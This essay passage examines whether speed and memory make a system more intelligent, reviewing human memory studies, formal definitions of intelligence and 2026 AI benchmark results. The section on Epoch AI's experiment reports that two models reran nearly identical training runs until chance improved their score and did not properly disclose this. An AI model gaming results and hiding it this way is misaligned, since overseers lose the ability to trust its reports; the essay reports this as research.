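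An exceptional memory for one kind of material need not extend to other kinds. People with *highly superior autobiographical memory* can say what they did on almost any date since childhood. The first person known to have it, whom James McGaugh and colleagues described in 2006, had been an average student and could not use her memory to learn her schoolwork. In 2012, Aurora LePort and colleagues tested eleven people with the condition. They recalled their own lives and public events far better than other people did, but performed about the same on most standard memory tests. In 2013, Lawrence Patihis and colleagues found that such people form false memories as easily as anyone else.

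A young chimpanzee may have beaten people at one memory task. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported testing Ayumu, a chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, on five numerals scattered across a screen. White squares then covered the numerals, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, Ayumu was right about 80% of the time and university students about 40%.

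But Ayumu had practised much more than the students. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people who practised the task both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson raised the same objection about practice in 2010. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than people. Even if they do, they would be ahead of us in one kind of storage but behind us in language, mathematics and most other things.

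Intelligence is much more closely connected with *working memory*, the small amount of information that a person can hold in mind and use. Mashburn et al. (2023) describe a dispute between psychologists who explain intelligence by speed and those who explain it by the ability to control attention, which working memory depends on. In 2002, Andrew Conway and colleagues compared these explanations in young adults and found that working memory predicted reasoning scores well, while speed and the ability to repeat a list did not. Schubert and Frischkorn add that under extreme time pressure, intelligence test scores become almost interchangeable with measures of working memory.

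If a larger working memory causes better reasoning, enlarging it should raise reasoning scores. In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues seemed to show this. Participants watched squares appear on a screen while listening to letters, and had to respond whenever a square's position or a letter matched the one a certain number of steps earlier. After up to nineteen days of training, they improved on reasoning tests, and those who trained longer improved more.

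The comparison group had done no training, so people in the trained group might have improved because they expected to or tried harder. When Thomas Redick and colleagues repeated the training in 2013 with a second group that practised an unrelated task, they found no gain in reasoning. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme then combined the results of 87 publications in 2016. Training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but they found no convincing evidence that it improved reasoning more than other activities did.

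This is weaker evidence against working memory than it looks. People who practise a memory task may simply learn tricks for that task, as someone who memorises cards does, without being able to hold any more in mind when they reason. (Schirner and colleagues similarly note that people who train to respond faster improve only on the tests they practised.) Actually doubling people's working memory might have a very different result, but nobody knows how to do that.

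### From the human range to machines

The correlations for speed and size are low partly because people differ little in both. Suppose every car in a race had an engine of between 95 and 105 horsepower. Engine power would barely predict the winner, because the drivers' skill would matter more, but a 1,000-horsepower engine would still help. Healthy adults' brains mostly differ in size by some tens of per cent, whereas the parts of a chip switch about ten million times faster than neurons fire. The weak correlations among humans are therefore not evidence that a very large lead in speed would be useless.

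They also aren't evidence that it would be decisive. The trend in humans comes from brains that share nearly the same design, and it already fails for elephants, whose brains differ from ours far less than a computer does.

The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly objects to extending g itself beyond people, in a blog exchange published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (*More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*). Pinker defends IQ as a measure of differences between people but considers it irrelevant to AI. He compares g to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines also tend to have better suspension and sound systems, so a single rating can summarise them, but it doesn't explain how engines work or help anyone design a "supervehicle". Pinker adds that if superintelligence meant very high scores on the parts of an IQ test, machines would have had it since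 the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already repeat strings of digits far better than any person.

The writer Sarah Constantin replied that Pinker's own defence of g counts against this. As Aaronson summarises her argument, g accounts for much of the variation in almost every intelligence test and correlates with physical features such as the thickness of the cortex, so it seems to measure something real. It might still make sense somewhat beyond the highest human level, though not to "godlike infinity". Pinker answered that a single factor can be extracted from any set of scores that rise and fall together, and that g is probably a general measure of how well someone's brain is working.

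Aaronson compared understanding instead of test scores, asking whether something could surpass the mathematician John von Neumann by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. The human brain had to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy, and it did not evolve to do algebra, so he saw no reason to think that it is close to the physical limit.

Constantin's argument works well for people. If slightly larger brains cause slightly higher intelligence, then a person whose brain had the same design but was somewhat larger than any so far could plausibly have a higher g than anyone has had. Aaronson's point about evolution also gives some reason to expect room for improvement. But neither argument shows how to convert a machine's speed or memory into a level of g.

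Pinker's objection is strongest where a machine's abilities aren't correlated as ours are. People who can repeat a long string of digits also tend to reason well, so we can infer something about a person's reasoning from this task. A tape recorder can repeat the digits too, but nobody would infer anything about its reasoning from that. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* extends this point to IQ tests, arguing that an AI's excellent score doesn't justify assuming that it has broad abilities beyond that kind of task. It adds that a machine could make an obvious mistake on an easy problem and still have outstanding general intelligence.

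## How can intelligence be measured apart from the resources it uses?

Psychologists designed IQ tests for people, so comparing people with machines requires another measure. The simplest approach would be to measure the hardware. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky recalls a senior AI researcher who suggested measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, its processing power and the rate at which its sensors take in information. If we accepted that measure, premise 2 would be true by definition.

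Yudkowsky thought the researcher should have treated these numbers as measures of resources used, not of intelligence. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra once made a similar complaint, that people counted lines of code as "lines produced" when they should count them as "lines spent". A programmer who solves a problem in a hundred lines has usually done better than one who needs a thousand. Likewise, Yudkowsky considers a system less intelligent than another if it needs more memory and processing power to do the same task.

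### Power and efficiency

Yudkowsky's measure starts with how good an outcome a system achieves, judged by the system's own preferences. The fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved gives the chance that a random choice would do as well. If that chance is one in a million, the system has exerted about 20 bits of *optimisation power*, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

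Opening a safe with a million possible combinations therefore takes 20 bits of optimisation power. But a thief who tries every combination gets the same score as one who guesses that the owner used a birthday. A commenter on the essay pointed out that if nobody counts time or resources, the best method is usually to try everything. So Yudkowsky divides optimisation power by the resources used, and defines intelligence as efficient optimisation.

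Critics reply that people don't use the word "intelligence" this way. Suppose a supercomputer reasons as well as an eight-year-old, and a phone with a thousandth of the computing power reasons as well as a seven-year-old. The phone has a much better program, but most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent.

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter side with the critics in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), calling resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every possible system has limited resources, the limits need no mention. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person, and argue that nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because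 its brain was smaller. One of the definitions they criticise comes from Kurzweil, whose own forecast started from hardware. He defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

Legg and Hutter think efficiency is worth measuring separately from intelligence. But in a follow-up essay, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky concedes that simply dividing by resources is "very naive", even as a measure of good design. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, yet Yudkowsky thinks the second is probably much better designed.

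A 40-bit target makes up about one in a trillion of the possibilities, so blind guessing would take roughly a trillion tries to hit it. An 80-bit target would take about 10²⁴ tries, but the second mind hit one with two trillion operations.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested describing a mind as economists describe a factory, by how much its output changes when each input changes. This approach fits the results of the logic contest, where MapleSat19 was the worst of the new solvers on the old computer but the best of them on the new computer, a change that no single ratio of output to resources could show. Yudkowsky objected that a mind's inputs and outputs, such as memories and essays, don't come in interchangeable units, but he accepted that it might only be possible to rank minds by which does better with the same resources.

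Efficiency also can't be the whole of general intelligence, because it favours simple tools. Winchell (2025), in *Can machines think efficiently?*, proposes a version of the Turing Test in which the judge sees how much energy each answer took. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, a calculator replies almost at once, a person takes about half a minute, and a language model passes the sum to a calculating program. The calculator would win easily on energy, for the same reason that a short multiplication program beats a brain on Choi's intelligence density. (Winchell's test also needs an instrument that could measure the energy of a person's thinking, which doesn't exist.)

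The researcher in Yudkowsky's story had a better point than the reply suggests. *A Definition of AGI* cites two 2024 studies which found that the capabilities of a range of AI systems correlate highly with the computation used to train them. Yudkowsky compared systems that do the same task, whereas these studies compared systems that differ in how much they can do. Among systems with broadly similar designs, hardware is a useful predictor of capability. But it doesn't measure capability, just as height doesn't measure children's reading ability, even though taller children read better, mainly because they are older.

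We need to know a system's power to judge what it could do to the world on the hardware it has. When deciding which of two designs to give more hardware, we need to know how efficiently each would use it. Power and efficiency are connected, because a more efficient system can do more with the same resources. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* adds that great power to shape the future takes a lot of computation, since a system has to predict the consequences of its actions.

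### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition, which is that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An *agent* is anything that takes in information and chooses actions. An *environment* is whatever it interacts with, such as a game or a maze. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number that tells the agent how well it is doing. They turn this into a formula:

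Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

- π is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probability of each possible action.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
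- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Complexity is different from size. A string of a trillion zeros is long, but a very short program can print it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. It halves with every extra bit of complexity, so a 10-bit environment counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one.

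The weights favour agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four terms, but its fifth is 58. Legg and Hutter note that intelligence tests count 10 as correct because it follows from the simplest rule, and they wanted agents that reason this way to score higher on average on their measure.

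Deep Blue would score very low. It played superb chess, but chess has a small weight in the score and Deep Blue could do nothing else. A simple program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation would outscore it, because almost every environment has some regularity that such a program can use.

The formula includes neither time nor memory. The agent and the environment take turns, and the agent can take as long as it needs. A program that thinks for a century before each action therefore scores the same as one that takes a microsecond, provided they choose the same actions. By this measure, Bostrom's speed superintelligence is as intelligent as the human mind it copies, unless it uses the extra speed to make better choices.

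Legg and Hutter treat storage the same way. They want to know how well a machine performs in a wide range of environments, and they "simply do not care" if it does well by looking up its answers in an impossibly large table like Block's.

More resources can still raise the score indirectly. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that rewards an agent for alternating between "up" and "down". The table-keeping program can't learn this because it ignores its own previous action, but a version that keeps statistics on the last two rounds can. In another environment, a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a small reward immediately, while climbing earns nothing until the next turn, when it earns much more. A program has to look two steps ahead to find that climbing is better. These improvements take more memory or computation, but they raise the score only because they lead to better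 actions.

The measure does reflect one kind of speed, sample efficiency. An agent that learns from fewer rounds can start earning high rewards sooner, which tends to raise its score.

Nobody can calculate the exact score of any real system, because no program can work out K for every environment. The best possible agent, which Hutter called AIXI, is a mathematical ideal. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating the score by testing an agent on many simulated environments, with a computable substitute for K that also counts how long the environment's program takes to run, but not how long the agent takes.

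The ranking of two agents can also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. In a language with a single short command for "chess", chess would have a large weight and Deep Blue would look far more intelligent. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple languages to matter little for very capable agents, but they say nobody has found an elegant solution to this dependence on language.

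The measure is also hard to use for comparing machines with people, because it gives complex environments very little weight. An environment that takes a 1,000-bit program to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of text. Describing the job of running a hospital would take far more. If two agents differed only in their ability to do one such job, their scores would be practically identical. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, would score much higher than some learning algorithms. The measure makes the idea of general intelligence precise, but a small lead in score could go with a huge lead in the work people care about, or a large lead in score with a small one.

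### Chollet's measure

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can do much more, but the child may learn faster. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, builds a definition around learning. For Chollet, an AI researcher, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some technical detail, the formula is:

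intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Someone has to choose which tasks to include and how much weight to give each. *Priors* are how much of the solution the system already has when it starts, and *experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Repetition counts as experience only if the learner needs it. If a fast learner needs ten lessons and a slow one needs a hundred, the fast learner's experience is ten lessons even if it sits through all hundred.

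*Generalisation difficulty* measures how different the new cases are from the training cases. In Chollet's example, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and then has to classify −0.1, which is "true". The simplest rule that fits the training points is "true if above zero", but it gets −0.1 wrong. A program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one takes more space but gets it right. In this case, the system handled the new point better by keeping information that seemed unnecessary during training.

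A system that starts with a complete solution to a task stored in memory has high priors and faces no generalisation difficulty, so its score for that task is close to zero. Irrelevant knowledge barely lowers the score, so a large memory isn't a disadvantage in itself. Chollet distinguishes the learner from the *skill program* it produces. A finished chess program is a product of intelligence, and Chollet warns against mistaking the product for the process. Block similarly credited the machine's puns to its programmer.

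The denominator in Chollet's formula doesn't include computation. If one system learns a game from five examples in a second and another needs a year on a supercomputer to learn it from the same five, they get the same score. Chollet says researchers could add efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk to the formula, but he thinks efficient use of information is the most useful kind for AI research at present. Yudkowsky and Chollet both define intelligence as a kind of efficiency, but they divide by different things, so a system can do very well on one measure and badly on the other.

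Chollet also sets conditions for comparing a machine with a person. Both must be able to learn the same tasks, they should start with similar knowledge, and the comparison should use a level of skill that both can reach. The more intelligent one is whichever needs less experience to reach that level. Chollet says that comparing the highest skill each system reaches is not a comparison of intelligence. Counting experience stops a developer from getting a high score through unlimited practice data. But the method is a poor test of vast superiority, because it leaves out tasks that only the machine can learn.

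In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) objects that generalisation difficulty is a ratio of two program lengths, which depend on the programming language. If the lengths are 1 and 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, they become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the same task has a difficulty of almost 1, the top of the scale. No program can calculate these lengths in general, or even approximate them to within a fixed error.

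This is a serious problem for the formula but not for the idea behind it. Gurevich accepts that learning new skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. In practice, Chollet relies on visual puzzles called ARC, in which the test-taker sees a few examples of a rule and has to apply it to a new case.

### Tests that score memory and speed

Both formulas leave out the machine's speed and size, but many tests of human intelligence include something like speed and size. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the model behind many of these tests, a hierarchy with general intelligence (*g*) at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities below those.

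Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this model for machines in *A Definition of AGI*. They left out physical abilities and gave ten components 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. The three memory components and speed therefore make up 40% of the total.

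This seems to support premise 2, but a system with a warehouse full of disks would score zero on long-term storage if it couldn't use them to learn from its experience. The tests check, for example, whether a system can describe the main conflict in a film it saw last weekend, or keep following a correction that a user made some time ago.

Speed is different, because a faster chip can help directly. Speed is measured with ten subtests worth one point each, including reading, copying text, simple arithmetic, reacting to a signal and drawing circles with a mouse. A system that answered everything perfectly but took a week over each answer would not be an AGI under this definition, though it would get full credit under Legg and Hutter's formula.

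Scores are also capped at 100%, the score of a system that matches a highly proficient, well-educated adult on everything tested. A system that reads a million times faster than a person still gets at most one point for reading speed. So even though the measure counts speed as part of intelligence, a system can't gain an enormous lead in measured intelligence just by being much faster.

Human intelligence tests include speed and working memory partly because both correlate with other abilities in people. Legg and Hutter point out that some of the memory and arithmetic tasks in those tests are trivial for a computer, so its scores on them are weak evidence of its intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adds that "memory" means different things for computers and people. We can buy more memory for a computer or find that its memory is full, but neither makes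 sense for a person. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing what a system remembers instead of how much it can store.

The choice of weights is harder to defend. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and nothing on long-term storage. Its speed adds nine points to the total, as many as a score of 90% on general knowledge would add. Reynolds argues that the two scores are not equivalent, because a system that can't retain anything new lacks something essential to general intelligence, whereas a slow but knowledgeable system may not.

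Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that a single total can mislead. A system with no long-term storage, and so a kind of amnesia, could still score 90% overall. They recommend reporting all ten scores.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores using other kinds of average that give more weight to low scores. One of these is the *geometric mean*, which for ten scores means multiplying them together and taking the tenth root. Nine scores of 100% and one of zero have an ordinary average of 90% but a geometric mean of zero. On the speed subtests, a model that passes three and fails seven scores 30% with an ordinary average but almost zero with this method.

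Which method is better depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which fits the geometric mean better than the average they use. They note that developers often make up for poor long-term storage by giving a model a very long text to work from, but that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that take days or weeks. It would work well for a small task, such as remembering a shopping list.

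### Three systems and four rankings

Suppose three systems take a test of unfamiliar puzzles, using identical chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. A person takes a minute per puzzle.

| System | Accuracy after full training | Operations per puzzle | Time per puzzle | Training examples needed to reach 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10¹⁸ | 17 minutes | 1,000,000 |
| B | 80% | 10¹⁵ | 1 second | 20,000 |
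| C | 70% | 10¹⁷ | 100 seconds | 100 |

We can apply a simplified version of each measure. For Legg and Hutter's, we assume that the accuracy figures already give simpler puzzles more weight. For Chollet's, we assume that all three systems start with the same knowledge, and we use the number of examples as a rough stand-in for experience. For the composite, accuracy counts for 80% and speed for 20%. A system gets full marks for speed if it is at least as fast as a person, and proportionally fewer if it is slower.

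| Measure | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance alone (Legg and Hutter) | 95 | 80 | 70 | A, B, C |
| Accuracy points per 10¹⁵ operations | 0.095 | 80 | 0.7 | B, C, A |
| Examples needed to reach 70% (Chollet) | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 100 | C, B, A |
| Composite of accuracy and speed | 77 | 84 | 68 | B, A, C |

Each measure gives a different ranking, and small changes to its rules change that ranking. If the composite gave accuracy and speed equal weight, C would rank above A. If Chollet's comparison required 90% accuracy instead of 70%, only A would qualify.

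If all three systems had chips a thousand times faster and used the extra speed only to finish sooner, they would make the same choices with the same number of operations after the same training, so their scores on the first three measures would not change. On the composite, A would rise from 77 to 96 and take first place, ahead of B at 84 and C at 76. Making the chips another million times faster would not change any of these scores.

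The systems could instead use the faster chips to do more computation on each puzzle. If B performs a thousand times as many operations and its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, it becomes more intelligent on Legg and Hutter's measure, but its accuracy per operation falls by a factor of nearly 900. Whether faster hardware makes a system more intelligent therefore depends on the measure and on what the system does with the extra speed.

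Chen judges definitions of intelligence by how satisfactory they are, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a proposed definition of a vague everyday concept is neither true nor false. A definition should be reasonably close to ordinary usage, exact, simple and useful for discovering general laws. After comparing six kinds of definition this way, Chen prefers one based on the ability to predict the future and to benefit from the predictions. This definition would add a fifth row to the table of measures, and perhaps a fifth order.

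### Does intelligence have one dimension?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that no single ranking of intelligence exists, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Such a ranking would let us order an octopus, a parrot, a horse and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, but nobody has a scientific way to do that. Squirrels can remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which people can't, but their minds are weaker than ours in other ways. Kelly sees intelligence as a mixture of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale. Pinker made a similar point by comparing *g* to a magazine's overall rating of cars.

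If one system is at least as good as another on every measure and better on some, we can rank them without deciding how much each measure matters. For example, a system D with 97% accuracy, 10¹⁴ operations per puzzle and only 50 training examples needed to reach 70% would come first on all four measures, whatever weights the composite used. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a *partial order* because it can leave some pairs unranked. A and B are one such pair, since A is more accurate but B uses fewer operations and learns from fewer examples.

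Kelly also doubts that any machine could be the best at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs and a tool that does many jobs does each worse than a specialised tool. After two hundred years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

This empirical claim is weaker than it looks. A superintelligence would only have to be better than people, who face trade-offs too, not better than every specialised machine. Trade-offs also matter most when resources are fixed. A computer with plenty of storage can hold a chess program, a translator and a calculator without making any of them worse. A lead in resources could therefore help a system to lead on many dimensions at once, provided it had good programs to store and could tell when to use each one.

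A harder problem for the reply is that requiring a lead on *every* dimension is too strict. By that standard, people aren't more intelligent than squirrels, because squirrels are better at remembering where they buried their acorns. Hendrycks and colleagues require a superintelligence to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", which allows for a few exceptions. But then someone has to decide which domains are of interest, and the more narrowly we divide them, the more exceptions we will find.

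The number of dimensions also depends on what we want to explain. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reduces the ten components of *A Definition of AGI* to two, one of which combines reasoning with working memory. A single number is useful for describing people because their scores on different abilities rise and fall together, and it would be useful for machines if their scores do the same.

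## Where do current AI systems stand against people?

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. It had also scored 13.3% on a set of puzzle games that people can solve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the low score to two settings. Changing them let the model keep what it had already worked out, without making it faster or better trained.

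We can't tell from a score alone why a machine did well or badly. To learn anything about premise 2, we have to ask how much of each result could be due to storage or speed.

### Games without instructions

The games come from ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzle tests. Players get no instructions, so they have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. A model plays through a *harness*, the software that shows it the game and passes on its moves.

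The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, and eventually its earlier moves too, like a chess player forgetting the plan every turn. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and summarising old moves instead of deleting them, raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote only a sixth as much text, presumably because it no longer had to work everything out again.

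OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, nearly completed the ARC-AGI-3 test in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares its scores under two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes a model saves, and the other preserves its reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores for newer models.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
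|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

People have solved all of the games, though that doesn't mean every person can solve every game.

The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the score to the software around the model. That seems too strong, because Sol reached only 38.3% with a similar harness, although on a different set of games. Astra itself must therefore have contributed to the score. The second harness arguably gives the fairer comparison, since people also remember their plans from one move to the next.

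Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them. This is a better procedure for learning a game, which a faster chip would not provide.

Astra also cost less to run at higher reasoning effort, because it needed fewer moves when it reasoned longer about each one. With the standard harness, it scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817.

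The previous version, ARC-AGI-2, has static puzzles instead of games, and ARC Prize put the cost of its human testers at about $17 a puzzle. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 using four modest graphics chips for twelve hours. With chips renting for about a dollar an hour each and a hundred or more puzzles in the test, that is under 50 cents a puzzle. On ARC-AGI-3, Frieder's agents scored 75.56% using one chip for nine hours. They kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the hypotheses they had ruled out.

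Faisal reports that the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The contest limits the hardware that entries can run on, so bigger machines at test time can't explain much of the rise. However, the language models behind many entries took far more computation to train.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, called Astra's result impressive but denied that it proved general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expects such models to do best where a computer can check the answer and to struggle with open-ended work in the real world.

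### Open problems in mathematics

Machines are furthest ahead of people in mathematics, the clearest example of a field where a computer can check the answer. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

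Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. If the AI systems were succeeding through speed alone, we might expect most of their results to be counterexamples, since a fast computer can try many cases.

OpenAI released the largest batch of mathematical results on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, of which 63% were full solutions. They estimate very roughly that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens, or about three hours of computing.

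Twenty million tokens is about 15 million words, which a fast typist could produce in a year of full-time work. One million tokens would take two and a half weeks. Mathematicians had already spent far longer than that on many of these problems, and most of what they thought never reached paper. So lack of time can't be the main reason people had failed where the model succeeded.

Speed and copying do explain the size of the batch, since a mathematician who spent a month on each of the 4,000 problems would need more than 300 years. The price is also low. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to solve ten earlier problems cost roughly $2,000 in total.

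Storage clearly helped, because OpenAI's model must have stored a trick to use it in its solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports finding a favourite trick of his in both solutions, along with two papers that use it. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. Other mathematicians could read the same papers, but none of them had seen that the trick would work on these problems.

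Solving a problem listed as open sometimes only requires remembering an existing solution. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The site changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, but some had been solved years earlier and nobody had connected the solutions to the list. Remembering is unlikely to explain a solution to one of the most famous problems, because mathematicians would have noticed an earlier one.

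In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers from 1859. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the formal proof as 17 million lines of code, and *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) puts the AI's explanation of it at over 250,000 pages. Reading the explanation at two minutes a page would take four years of full-time work. A person could hardly have written it, so speed and storage were probably indispensable here.

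They seem to have mattered less for another famous problem, which OpenAI's model tackled in the October batch. *Hilbert's tenth problem* asks whether a single procedure can tell which equations built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications have solutions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no procedure can do this for whole-number solutions, but the version for fractions stayed open. As Leech and colleagues explain, nobody could find a suitable formula for picking out the whole numbers among the fractions. The model's proof does not need one. It relies on two other new results from the same batch and is 62 pages long, a length a person could have written given the idea.

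### Medical questions and exams

In *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's comparison of its GPT-5.6 models with physicians. Physicians from the matching speciality wrote answers to difficult medical requests, with unlimited time and web access. Other physicians then rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them. All the GPT-5.6 models did significantly better than the physicians who wrote answers.

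Unlimited time should remove most of the model's advantage in speed, and the web removes much of its advantage in storage. However, a busy doctor may not take the extra time, and completeness was one of the raters' five criteria, which may favor a model because it can easily write a longer answer.

Storage should help even more with *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test with difficult questions in so many academic subjects that no individual could do well in all of them. A team with one specialist per subject would be a fairer comparison.

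When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. Models at that time had already trained on a large part of the public internet and stored far more facts than any person, so a vast general memory was not enough for a high score. Newer models do far better, and most of that improvement must have come from better use of knowledge, from tools, or from learning specialised material.

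### Forecasting

Forecasting is a useful test because nobody can look up the answers in advance. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares its ten best-performing bots with ten professional forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20.03 points per question.

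Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, far more than the ten best bots did, so pooling more bots doesn't help if most of them forecast badly.

Other contests have had similar results. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters had probably matched skilled people on a separate test, ForecastBench, by July. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that these systems are usually ordinary models inside a program that leads them through a long research process. This makes them slower and more expensive than a chatbot.

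A forecasting bot can read far more articles about each question than a professional can, yet the best bots only matched the professionals. Perhaps bots get less out of each article. Or perhaps both are close to the limit of what anyone can predict from public information, in which case even a much more intelligent forecaster would do only slightly better. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

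### Rediscovering a research result

Machines still fall well short of people at some kinds of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper to invent a technique that improved on an older method as much as SDPO did. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access.

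GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave them a better score, and neither properly disclosed this.

The models had three thousand chip-hours, equal to four months of non-stop work for one chip, and could write code much faster than people. They mostly lacked good ideas, and they wasted some of that time trying to get good results by luck.

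Epoch AI could also check whether knowing the answer would help, because two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Neither fully reproduced the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but still didn't match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it, gave up after several discouraging experiments and did something less useful instead.

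This was only one task, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. It was also a demanding task, since most people given the same chips would have achieved nothing.

### The same number of hours

Speed helps most when time is short. In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published *RE-Bench*, which gave human experts and AI agents the same seven problems in AI research engineering. Given two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. Given eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and given 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but they soon stopped finding better ones.

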